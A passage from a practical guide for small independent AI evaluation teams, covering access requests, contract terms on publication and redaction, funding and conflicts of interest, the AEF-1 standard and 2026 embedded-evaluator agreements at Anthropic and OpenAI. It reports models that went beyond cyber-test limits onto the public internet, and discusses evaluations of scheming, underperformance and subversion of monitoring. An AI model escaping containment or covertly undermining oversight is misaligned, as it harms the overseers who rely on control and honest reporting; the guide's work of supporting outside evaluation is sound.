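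Two of these safeguards can interfere with the test. If the developer logs everything, its staff can read the project's held-out questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an environment in which the company cannot observe the tests. One compromise is to log accounts, times and volumes by default and open the contents only after a suspected breach. A ban on collecting outputs could also prevent the project from keeping the transcripts behind its findings, so the agreement should allow it to keep a stated number of transcripts for a stated period.

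The simplest way to share sensitive documents is often to have one or two people read them at the developer's office. Technical alternatives are less mature. Anthropic and the British institute have tested software that would let each side keep its material hidden from the other, but as of January 2026 they had tested it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### The incidents of August 2026

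Hurel and colleagues focused on harm caused by people. Three months later, OpenAI reported two incidents in which models went beyond the limits of cyber tests run by outside testers and acted on the public internet. Both tests used model versions with reduced safeguards.

One incident happened at the British institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic but had not told the models exactly how they could use it. The other happened at the security company Irregular, where a configuration mistake had connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. OpenAI attributed the incidents to the testing conditions combined with the models' growing abilities.

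The AI Security Institute detected the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until six days later. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported that the institute could resume most of its testing, after restricting internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing the design of its tests. Irregular also paused its evaluations and added safeguards.

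OpenAI promised to review how it approves internet access and reduced safeguards for outside testers. The review would also cover isolation, passwords, monitoring, when to stop a test and how quickly to report a problem. Testers can now expect questions on all of these, probably from other developers too. A developer has good reason to ask how a team of three would notice that it had lost control of a test, since this can happen even to a government institute with a large security team.

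A project that only asks a model questions can easily answer a developer's questions about containment, because the model needs no tools or internet access. A project that gives a model tools should block every connection the test does not need, because telling the model to stay offline does not prevent it from connecting. The project should also name the person who will watch each run, state what would make them stop it, and promise to tell the developer within a day if anything goes wrong. Tests should run overnight only if someone can watch them.

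### A minimum request and what to do if a developer refuses

For a small team with a question-and-answer test of a dangerous ability, a reasonable minimum is:

- a named checkpoint, in a helpful-only version with the classifiers off
- the model's full reasoning, or at least a summary of it
- the instructions, tools and reasoning settings that the released model will have
- a usage limit high enough to run the whole test several times
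- a statement on whether the developer's own tests for the same risk agree with the results
- 20 business days, with a contact who answers within one working day
- permission to keep a sample of transcripts

The request should also state what the team does not need, such as weights, customer data or training code. Including the size of the test helps show the developer that computing cost is not the obstacle. For example, running 100 short questions ten times might cost only about $200. A team that tests for deception should also ask for fine-tuning access, but should ask for activations only if it has someone who can analyse them.

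If a developer refuses, the project should find out which item caused the refusal and offer a substitute:

| What the developer refuses | Possible substitute | What the project can no longer claim |
|---|---|---|
| A helpful-only version | Developer's staff run some of the questions and return the transcripts | That it ran the test independently |
| The full reasoning | Staff search the reasoning for agreed signs of underperformance | That it checked for underperformance itself |
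| Fine-tuning | Staff fine-tune the model on the project's data | That it controlled the training |
| Internal results | A signed statement about named tests | That it verified those results |
| Twenty business days | One narrow question, with further tests after release | That it has ruled out a dangerous ability |

The first substitute exposes questions to the developer, so the project should use a separate batch that it is willing to lose. A short test can show that a model has an ability, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks one. If the team has only five days, it is better to look for one clear success than to estimate an average.

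Developers sometimes refuse access for reasons that a project can't change by improving its security or methods. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A project in this position can ask for access at a later date, prepare its test on the previous model, and run it on the new one when it becomes public.

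The project should also decide in advance which items it must have. For a test of dangerous knowledge, these are probably a version of the model that answers the questions and enough time to read the transcripts. If the developer offers less, the project can still run the test as practice and share the results privately with the developer. But it should decline to give an assessment, as Apollo declined to do for Claude Opus 4.6. Otherwise the system card may list the project among the model's testers even though its test could not have found the problem it was looking for.

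## Contract terms on publication, payment and independence

Once a project and a developer agree on access, they sign a contract that determines what the project may disclose afterwards. The developer's lawyers usually write the first draft. A small team can rarely rewrite all of it, so it helps to know which clauses are worth arguing about. The illustrative clauses below are in roughly the order a project meets them.

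| Clause | Restrictive version | Workable version | What the project loses under the restrictive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Covers everything the project learns or makes, and the contract itself | Covers material the developer marks as confidential, for a fixed period | It cannot explain how it tested the model, or why it is silent |
| Ownership | The developer owns the tests, data and report | The project owns them, and the developer may use the results internally | It may need permission to use its own benchmark elsewhere |
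| Review before publication | The project needs written approval | The developer has ten working days to point out errors and secrets | The developer can stop a report by not replying |
| Redaction | The developer may remove anything that is not public | The developer may remove listed kinds of information, and the report describes each gap | Readers take a partial account for a full one |
| Payment | The developer pays when it accepts the report | The developer pays a fixed fee, mostly in advance | It has a reason to soften the draft |
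| Conflicts of interest | The project may not reveal the payment | The project publishes payments, shareholdings, job talks and close relationships | Readers find out later and trust the work less |
| Disputes | The developer may end access at any time, in private | A neutral person hears disputes, and the project may announce that work ended early | It can lose access without anyone knowing |

### OpenAI's published terms

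OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers alongside its November 2025 account of outside testing. Some excerpts call the tester a "Supplier" and another refers to a "Researcher", so they probably come from different contracts.

Under the supplier wording, information about OpenAI, the terms of the agreement, and the tester's *work product* (what it produces under the contract) are confidential. The tester may publish its work only if the use is not commercial, the text reveals no confidential information, and OpenAI has approved it in writing. Outputs from unreleased models are also confidential, as is anything the tester discovers by using them. A model, version or snapshot counts as unreleased if the public cannot use it on the date when the tester proposes to publish.

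The wording for researchers is looser. It exempts a noncommercial research publication from confidentiality if OpenAI has approved the publication or if the results come from a publicly available version. Confidentiality also ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

Suppose a project tests an early checkpoint in March and the final version in April, and OpenAI releases the final version on 1 May. Before May, the project needs OpenAI's approval to publish anything under either wording. On release day its position would be roughly this:

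| Source of the result | Supplier wording | Researcher wording |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint, tested in March | Confidential, needs approval | Confidential, needs approval |
| Final version, tested in April | No longer from an unreleased model, but still needs approval | Probably free for noncommercial research |
| Public model, tested from 1 May | Probably free if the project tests it outside the contract | Free for noncommercial research |

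A tester bound by the supplier wording could therefore say almost nothing about its results on release day unless OpenAI had already approved the text. It could rerun the test through an ordinary customer account and publish those results, although the public model will have its safeguards on. The contract should state that it does not cover such tests.

Waiting for the restrictions to expire helps only a little. Under the researcher wording, the March results can be published two years later, unless OpenAI regards them as a trade secret, but by then the model will probably be obsolete. The published supplier passages contain no time limit, and waiting for the model's release won't help if OpenAI never releases it.

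The wording on versions and snapshots affects many testers because developers often give them checkpoints. Results from a checkpoint stay confidential under this definition even if the checkpoint is nearly identical to the final model, as OpenAI has said of its own.

OpenAI has good reasons for some of this, since an unapproved report could reveal an unannounced product or help a competitor. It also seems to allow more in practice than its contracts require, since it let Apollo publish the unflattering scheming results for o1. OpenAI says it reviews reports to protect confidential information and check facts, but the published clause does not limit it to those two grounds or set a deadline for a reply. A project can ask OpenAI to write its stated practice into the contract, and OpenAI would find it hard to refuse on principle.

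According to the excerpts, the tester either keeps the right to use its work for research or receives that right through a licence from OpenAI, which implies that OpenAI owns the work in some cases. A project should attach to the contract a list of the questions, code and data it already had, and state that it owns these and any improvements to them. Otherwise, a group that fixes twenty bad questions during the work may need OpenAI's permission to run the corrected benchmark on Google's models.

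A project with little bargaining power should concentrate on securing the right to state a few facts without the developer's approval: which version it tested, for how long, with what access, and whether the developer blocked any of its findings. These facts reveal very little about the model, and OpenAI has accepted a right of this kind for Apollo's 2026 pilot.

### Redaction

Redaction is less drastic than refusing approval, because the report is still published. For its autumn 2026 work on Anthropic, METR gave the company the right to remove any non-public information. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

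METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A small project can easily copy this table, with rows such as "results of the company's own virology test: seen, supports our conclusion, removed by the company". Readers still cannot check the conclusion, but they know how much of it they have to take on trust. Even a good disclosure clause has limits, because METR warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing the information it had agreed to withhold.

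In its September 2026 open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked for narrower terms, under which redactions would be time-limited and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's stated reason might well fit under intellectual property or public safety, so limiting redaction to these grounds would not have changed much in that case. It would, however, stop a developer from removing a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

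### Payment and sources of funding

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in money, computing credits or both, though some decline. It says that no payment depends on the results. That condition is essential, but assessors still have an incentive to write favorable reports if they expect those to lead to more work.

| Source of funding | Incentive it creates | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
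| Fees from developers | To keep the client | Fixed fees and a limit on developers' share of revenue |
| Computing credits | To choose tests the credits cover and avoid losing them | Disclosing the amount and paying for some runs independently |
| Philanthropy | To study what donors care about and avoid upsetting them | Unrestricted gifts and disclosure of donors' interests |
| Government | To follow official priorities | Grants lasting several years, with a right to publish |
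| Pooled industry fund | To satisfy the fund's managers and the industry as a whole | Outside governance and rotation of assessors |

Some evaluators think developers should pay for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for fair compensation, modelled on larger and better-established industries. FAR.AI charges companies market rates where practical because it does not want to subsidise them. It also limits revenue from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its annual total, according to its page *We are committed to transparency*.

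A cap like this suits a large organisation better than a small one. A group with an annual budget of $500,000 could accept only $50,000 from all developers together, which might not cover one serious engagement. It would be more realistic for such a group to publish each fee and charge only enough to cover its costs.

A project that could not run its main test without a developer's free computing credits depends on that developer almost as much as one that takes fees, even though credits cannot pay salaries. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For long hacking tests, the credits can be worth more than the project spends on staff.

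Philanthropic funding makes evaluators somewhat more independent of developers, but perhaps less than it appears. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce publishes how much of its revenue comes from developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves.

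These donors cannot direct Transluce's work, and some may want it to be critical. But losing 38% of revenue would hurt most nonprofits, and many of the donors' fortunes presumably depend on how well their employers do. Transluce deserves credit for publishing the figure, which its critics can use against it. The figure counts only people who were employees when they gave, so it leaves out donations from anyone who had left even a month earlier.

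Government funding avoids a commercial tie to the developer. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a working paper from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes tests built by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by third parties with grants, and by companies. Grants probably leave a small project the most freedom, because a contractor has to deliver what the agency ordered. Grants and contracts both depend on budgets and priorities that can change with an election.

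### The AI Assessment Fund and a federal clearinghouse

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund so that companies would not pay their assessors directly. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. That would be about $10 million to $50 million per company, based on the paper's spending figures of $19 billion to $100 billion each. The paper compares this amount to the average audit fee of a large American listed company.

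The fund, not the company, would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum could convene the founding members and provide the initial money, but an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would need good security and a track record in red-teaming. They would rotate after a set period so none became too comfortable with one company, and they would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

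Koivula and Tlaie's main cautionary example is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud while auditing the energy company Enron, which was paying it millions in consulting fees. They also cite research on financial auditing that found such incentives skewed findings in management's favour. The comparison is apt, but Andersen's clients at least had a legal duty to have an audit, whereas AI developers could leave a voluntary fund after a report they disliked.

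The sums are large for this field. A contribution of $10 million would pay for roughly 17 to 33 audits at the lowest assurance level, which are estimated to cost $300,000 to $600,000 each. But paying for an audit does not secure access, because a company that still decides who may use its unreleased model can let the fund manage the money and reject the fund's assessor. The requirement for a track record would also exclude many new groups, unless the fund set aside some money for small first projects.

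The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Neutral assignment removes the incentive to please a future client more completely than any disclosure rule could. But it requires government action, and a project negotiating this winter cannot wait for that. The project can instead ask a funder to pay for a particular assessment before the developer sees any results, so that at least the funding is settled independently.

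### AEF-1 and how evaluators apply it

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) is the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt to standardise these terms. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025, according to the *Governance* page of Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum. The standard comes with a checklist that evaluators can complete and publish with their results.

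SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes its own practices under the standard's five requirements. Transluce wrote its conflict-of-interest policy to meet requirement 2.3 of the standard, under which evaluators must publish and follow such a policy.

| AEF-1 requirement | SecureBio's practice | Transluce's independence policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | Requests versions without safety filters or safety training, and reports when access was insufficient | Outside the policy's scope |
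| Minimal conflicts of interest | Sometimes charges companies for costs, never depending on results, and discloses funding and other conflicts | Holds no shares in developers, and recuses anyone who works for a developer or has a significant financial interest in it from evaluating its systems |
| Control over the analysis | Chooses the methods and controls the write-up of its own reports | Accepts no money that gives a funder editorial control |
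| Transparent methods and results | Reports tools, settings, model versions, length of access and results | Discloses paid evaluations and computing credits |
| Protection of sensitive information | Withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, and says whether this affects the conclusions | Outside the policy's scope |

The requirement on conflicts has at least three parts besides any rule on payment. Under 2.2, the company being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Requirement 2.3 covers the published policy, and 2.4 covers disclosure of particular conflicts, such as owning shares in the developer or having a second job there.

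SecureBio lets developers read a report before publication and point out confidential business information, but they may not remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. When disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's, so readers don't have to rely on a summary in a system card. When it runs private tests for developers, it gives them only summary scores and withholds the solutions. The same rule would have made the FrontierMath dispute over who held the solutions much less likely.

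In its open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum names three evaluators as early adopters of its AEF-1 standard: SecureBio, Transluce in its evaluation of mental health behaviour, and METR in its early-2026 report on four developers. The standard will affect contracts more when developers also commit to it, because evaluators cannot give themselves access or a right to publish. For now, a small project can attach AEF-1 to its proposal and ask the developer to mark any requirement it cannot accept. Attaching the standard also shows the developer that other groups ask for the same things.

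### The dispute over evaluators' independence

In the most detailed criticism of AEF-1, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that the checklist's questions are too narrow. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no.

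One evaluator on METR's autumn assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR recorded no simultaneous employment on its checklist. Bak-Coleman's evidence appears to come from METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers about a conflict that the standard did not require it to report. In another of his examples, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on its early-2026 report, which covered OpenAI, and METR did not mention the earlier job on the checklist.

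The standard also does not expressly stop a rival of the developer from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator would have to disclose any shares the rival held in it. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became one of OpenAI's assessors in November 2026. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds the stake, but readers of Goodfire's findings about OpenAI would want to know about the investment.

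These criticisms are mostly right and easy to act on. Barring everyone with a recent tie to a developer would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, but disclosing ties takes little effort. A small project could list all jobs, consulting and shareholdings from the past four years, the same period the scientific journal PNAS uses for competing interests. It could also keep anyone who is discussing a job with a developer off that developer's evaluation.

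Bak-Coleman's broader argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) is harder to answer with a checklist. He traces links among the Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities connected to effective altruism. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how the public would react if oil companies and evaluators of their environmental record had the same links. He expects the reply that some donors have given away their shares and some former employees have sold theirs, but says he is concerned with the structure and how it looks to outsiders, whatever the individuals intend.

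Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has there. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were held to the rules for accountants.

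Some of the attacks are also political. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to the political opinions of METR's chief executive and to METR's work with the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that gets much of its money from the American government. The report identifies no finding that these opinions or ties distorted, so it is weak evidence about METR's evaluations. But it does suggest that a project cannot escape criticism by replacing philanthropic money with government money.

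Curi reported a more specific complaint about a lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The investigator is married to Paul Christiano, who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judge the models.

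METR's reply on timing answers the charge that the investigator's husband held the post during the work. In that reply, METR does not say whether he was already discussing the post. A rule that covers only current positions is too weak because it would miss such discussions. The reply that the community is small explains why the ties exist but gives outsiders no way to tell which ones matter.

The two main accusations also imply different errors. An evaluator who wants to keep a developer's goodwill would tend to understate risks, while one whose donors believe AI could be catastrophic might overstate them. These pressures do not cancel out, because one may affect how an evaluator words its conclusions and the other what it chooses to study. None of these critics shows that a tie to a developer or donor changed a particular result. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold,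 which is some evidence that it does not simply defer to developers, but one disagreement cannot show how many others an evaluator left out.

Dependence on access is the most serious complaint. It affects every evaluator, whatever its politics or donors, and disclosure does not remove it. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 cannot deal with it either. A project can reduce the pressure by working with several developers, keeping enough funding to survive losing one of them, and always having some work under way on public models.

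### Disputes and retaliation

The evaluators largely accept that this pressure exists. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. That would include not filing retaliatory lawsuits and continuing to fund evaluators after an unwelcome report. A project cannot rely on a company's general policies for this protection because Stanford HAI found gaps in them.

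OpenAI's published excerpts include no procedure for disputes. A project can propose a short one, with a different step for each kind of disagreement:

- **Facts.** The developer sends corrections with evidence. If the project still disagrees, it publishes the developer's objection next to its finding.
- **Redactions.** A neutral person whom both sides chose at the start, and who has signed the same confidentiality agreement, decides within five working days.
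- **Early termination.** The developer may end the work, but the project may announce the date, the reason given and how much of the test it had finished.
- **Money.** The project keeps what it has earned up to that date, and the developer cannot reclaim it because of the findings.

A developer is most likely to resist the neutral person, because an outsider would then have the final say over its secrets. A reasonable fallback is to let the developer decide, as long as the project may report the disagreement in one sentence. The right to announce an early end matters more, because a company that has to explain a dismissal to journalists and customers will be more careful about dismissing an evaluator than one that can do it quietly.

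## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in autumn 2026 use many of these clauses. The agreements concern *embedded evaluators*, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

Evaluators had asked for this because testing a finished model reveals only part of what can go wrong. According to Apollo Research, tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo also said that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. Someone with an ordinary account cannot tell whether a company monitors all internal use of a model, or what its staff do after a warning.

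In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei wrote that the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside some banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

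### Staff, length and access

| Agreement | Staff and length | What the evaluators study | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, ongoing | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools and systems, nearly on the terms of Anthropic's own risk team |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
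| OpenAI and Transluce | On-site staff, six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts |
| OpenAI and METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then monitoring | Checkpoints and records from that run |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software |

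Anthropic gave METR general access, so METR's staff can follow a question from one system to another. OpenAI gives each assessor what the assessment needs, which can include source code, training data and conversations with researchers. General access is better for finding problems that nobody expected. OpenAI's approach is easier to secure, and a small team can prepare more easily because it knows what material it will receive.

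Apollo's assignment is the most precisely defined. OpenAI wants outsiders to test *safety claims*, which Constantin describes as specific assertions about a model that evidence can test. A developer that makes such a claim also has to spell out when it applies and what it takes for granted. Apollo is testing four of them:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring it out.
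3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Staff or monitoring systems would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

*Subversion* here means a model's attempt to undermine the mechanisms that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) argues that a developer must be able to make all four claims confidently to continue safely. The list is useful to smaller projects because each claim calls for different skills. A group that is good at reading training data could work on only the first claim.

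METR has more freedom at OpenAI than the table suggests. OpenAI chose the training run, but within it METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. METR cannot use this assessment to compare that run with others.

Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to monitor and debug training, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work is supplementation in the Frontier Model Forum's terms. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is not an outside check on the company.

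### SecureBio, Accenture and the question of money

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. SecureBio's inclusion is encouraging for specialists. It had already supplied Anthropic with virology tests for at least a year, and its record of useful work on one risk probably mattered more than its size.

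Accenture is a very different evaluator. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in their arrangement over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year each, compared with METR's recent $71 million in commitments.

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic, so in that sense it is less dependent than a nonprofit might be. But an investment this large seems hard to reconcile with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other commercial business, unless the money pays only for evaluation. Readers of a favourable report from Accenture would have good reason to check what else the two companies do together.

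Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, devices and temporary workspace. METR also took no money from Anthropic for its autumn assessment. Refusing payment makes an evaluator more believable, but it also favours groups with generous donors. Three staff earning $150,000 a year each would cost about $52,000 in wages over six weeks, before overheads. A small project that wants to follow Transluce's example needs a grant to cover the placement before it starts negotiating.

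### What the evaluators may publish

METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic confirmed both points.

The redactions in that assessment matter more than usual because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain how to interpret it as a whole. Readers lose little by relying on an evaluator's summary when the evidence is clear, but here other experts might have reached a different conclusion if they had been able to see the redacted material.

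OpenAI's terms have become less restrictive in some respects. In June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. Under the autumn agreements, Apollo will publish two reports, and Transluce has editorial control over its own report, though OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions. This is a clear improvement for evaluators, because OpenAI must at least identify the passages it wants removed.

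The permitted grounds for redaction are still wide:

| Agreement or proposal | What the developer may redact | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's autumn work on Anthropic | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether a finding depended on it |
| Transluce and OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, on request | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
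| Apollo and OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Only what protects certain critical interests, for a limited time | — |

Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public, so the first two agreements let a developer remove nearly any evidence. Apollo's wording is the best of the three because it rules out one bad reason for removing evidence, but it would be hard to enforce. An unfavourable finding about training usually rests on confidential data, and OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove the data without mentioning the finding.

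For that reason, Apollo's right to explain the effect of a redaction is probably more useful than the limit on OpenAI's reasons for redacting. If Apollo concludes that a training method rewarded deception and OpenAI removes the examples, Apollo can still publish the conclusion, add that readers cannot check it, and say how confident it would be without the missing examples. A later evaluator that can get only one of these two clauses should choose the right to explain.

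**Internal-only models.** Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement prevents it from publishing results about such models, so the public report will cover only released ones. If an internal model regularly deceived its users while the released models behaved well, the public report could be reassuring even if it included everything the agreement allows. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management would know about the deception.

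OpenAI's reason for this clause is understandable, since a result could reveal an unannounced product. But Apollo wanted embedded evaluators partly because of the risks of internal use, and the clause keeps results about those risks from the public. A later project could propose that the restriction end when OpenAI releases the model or after a fixed period, whichever comes first. If OpenAI refuses, the project can ask to publish one sentence on whether its findings on internal models were broadly consistent with the rest of its report.

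**Employee statements.** Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI calls this confirmation *attestation*. If OpenAI declines to attest to the information, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

If an engineer tells an evaluator over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October, the evaluator can ask OpenAI to attest to it or look for the gap in the system's logs. Finding the gap would establish the fact without an attestation. If the logs are outside the agreed access and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, the evaluator can report only that it asked for an attestation and did not get one.

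The rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and a quotation could cause trouble for someone who spoke casually. The rule also makes records much more valuable than conversations, so evaluators should use interviews mainly to learn which documents exist, and request them the same day. A project negotiating a similar clause should add a deadline, because the published terms cover a refusal but not a developer that never answers.

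**Time before publication.** OpenAI's September principles gave developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and its November protocol includes a responsible disclosure period. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a judgement that a risk assessment was too optimistic, because there is nothing to patch. A project could accept a delay of, say, thirty days for security flaws and ten working days for everything else.

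### Staffing, access requests and disputes

OpenAI must review and approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could also use a vague concern about confidentiality to exclude someone who has criticised it. A small project should ask for written reasons for any rejection and for the right to publish how many people the company rejected. It should also propose a substitute, because a team of three that loses its only specialist may be unable to do the assessment. OpenAI's protocol also covers disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, so evaluators should check how it affects anyone who may later want a job there.

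Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In its report, Transluce will list what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is a good clause for a small team to copy because it takes almost no effort, reveals no secrets, and gives the developer a reason to refuse fewer requests, since it expects readers to see its refusals.

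Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly, which would help if the executives are the problem. The committee still belongs to an organisation with a stake in OpenAI's success, so a neutral person whom both sides chose would be more independent. Still, direct access to a board committee is a good result for a first contract with a large developer.

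In another dispute, OpenAI dismissed researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. How troubling this is depends on what they shared and whether anyone had authorised it. A company can reasonably dismiss someone who gives trade secrets to outsiders, even well-meaning ones. But if METR needed the information to judge a safety risk, other employees would learn from the dismissals to say as little as possible to evaluators.

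Evaluators depend on staff who feel able to talk. Before an embedded assessment starts, the developer should tell its employees in writing which evaluators they may speak to and on which subjects, and that it will not punish them for answering honestly. The evaluator should see this message, and should refuse material that arrives outside the agreed channels until both sides have settled how to handle it, since the employee who sent it may have more to lose than the evaluator.

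### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Altman had promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's pilot falls short of that, and Transluce acknowledged that its own access did too. According to EconoTimes, Apollo said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. In its announcement, Apollo called the project a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations.

Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because it was voluntary and the four organisations were good choices, but wrote that it did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, a broader set of company pledges, a claim Mowshowitz found plausible. OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's commitment, and that omission seemed to Mowshowitz like a retreat from it.

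OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says that access depends on what each evaluation needs. This is a fair defence of the pilot as a starting point. An evaluator with a narrow question about one training run does not need the company's entire source code, and the August incidents at outside testers gave OpenAI a good reason to be careful. But OpenAI's explanation only weakly answers the charge that Altman promised something else, because an employee can usually look into a new concern without first negotiating an amendment.

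OpenAI and Apollo may disagree over scope partly because the work is divided into stages. Apollo announced that it would study training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI split the assessment into two stages, and Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on the rest. If OpenAI has so far opened only the first stage, Apollo's complaint could be fair about the current scope but not about the whole plan. But Apollo's staff know the plan and still objected, so the staging probably does not fully explain the disagreement.

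Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. That is quite likely for at least one of the four claims, because Apollo cannot judge whether models have attempted subversion during internal use if it sees only records from training. Apollo has the right to list the questions it could not assess, and a report that did so honestly would still be useful.

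A later evaluator can avoid much of this by defining the scope as a list of named models, training runs, record types and dates. A phrase like "access to relevant training data" lets the developer decide what is relevant. OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, which will be the better test of OpenAI's intentions. If its terms are much like the pilot's, Mowshowitz's reading will have been correct.

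### Whether METR's findings changed anything at Anthropic

Anthropic has a longer record to examine because METR had reviewed its risk reports for a year before the six evaluators began working there. METR published its first review, of a pilot report on sabotage, in October 2025.

METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It thought the first version generally presented its evidence clearly, and it gave substantive feedback. Anthropic evidently revised the report between those dates, but it is unclear from the dates alone how much of the revision METR prompted.

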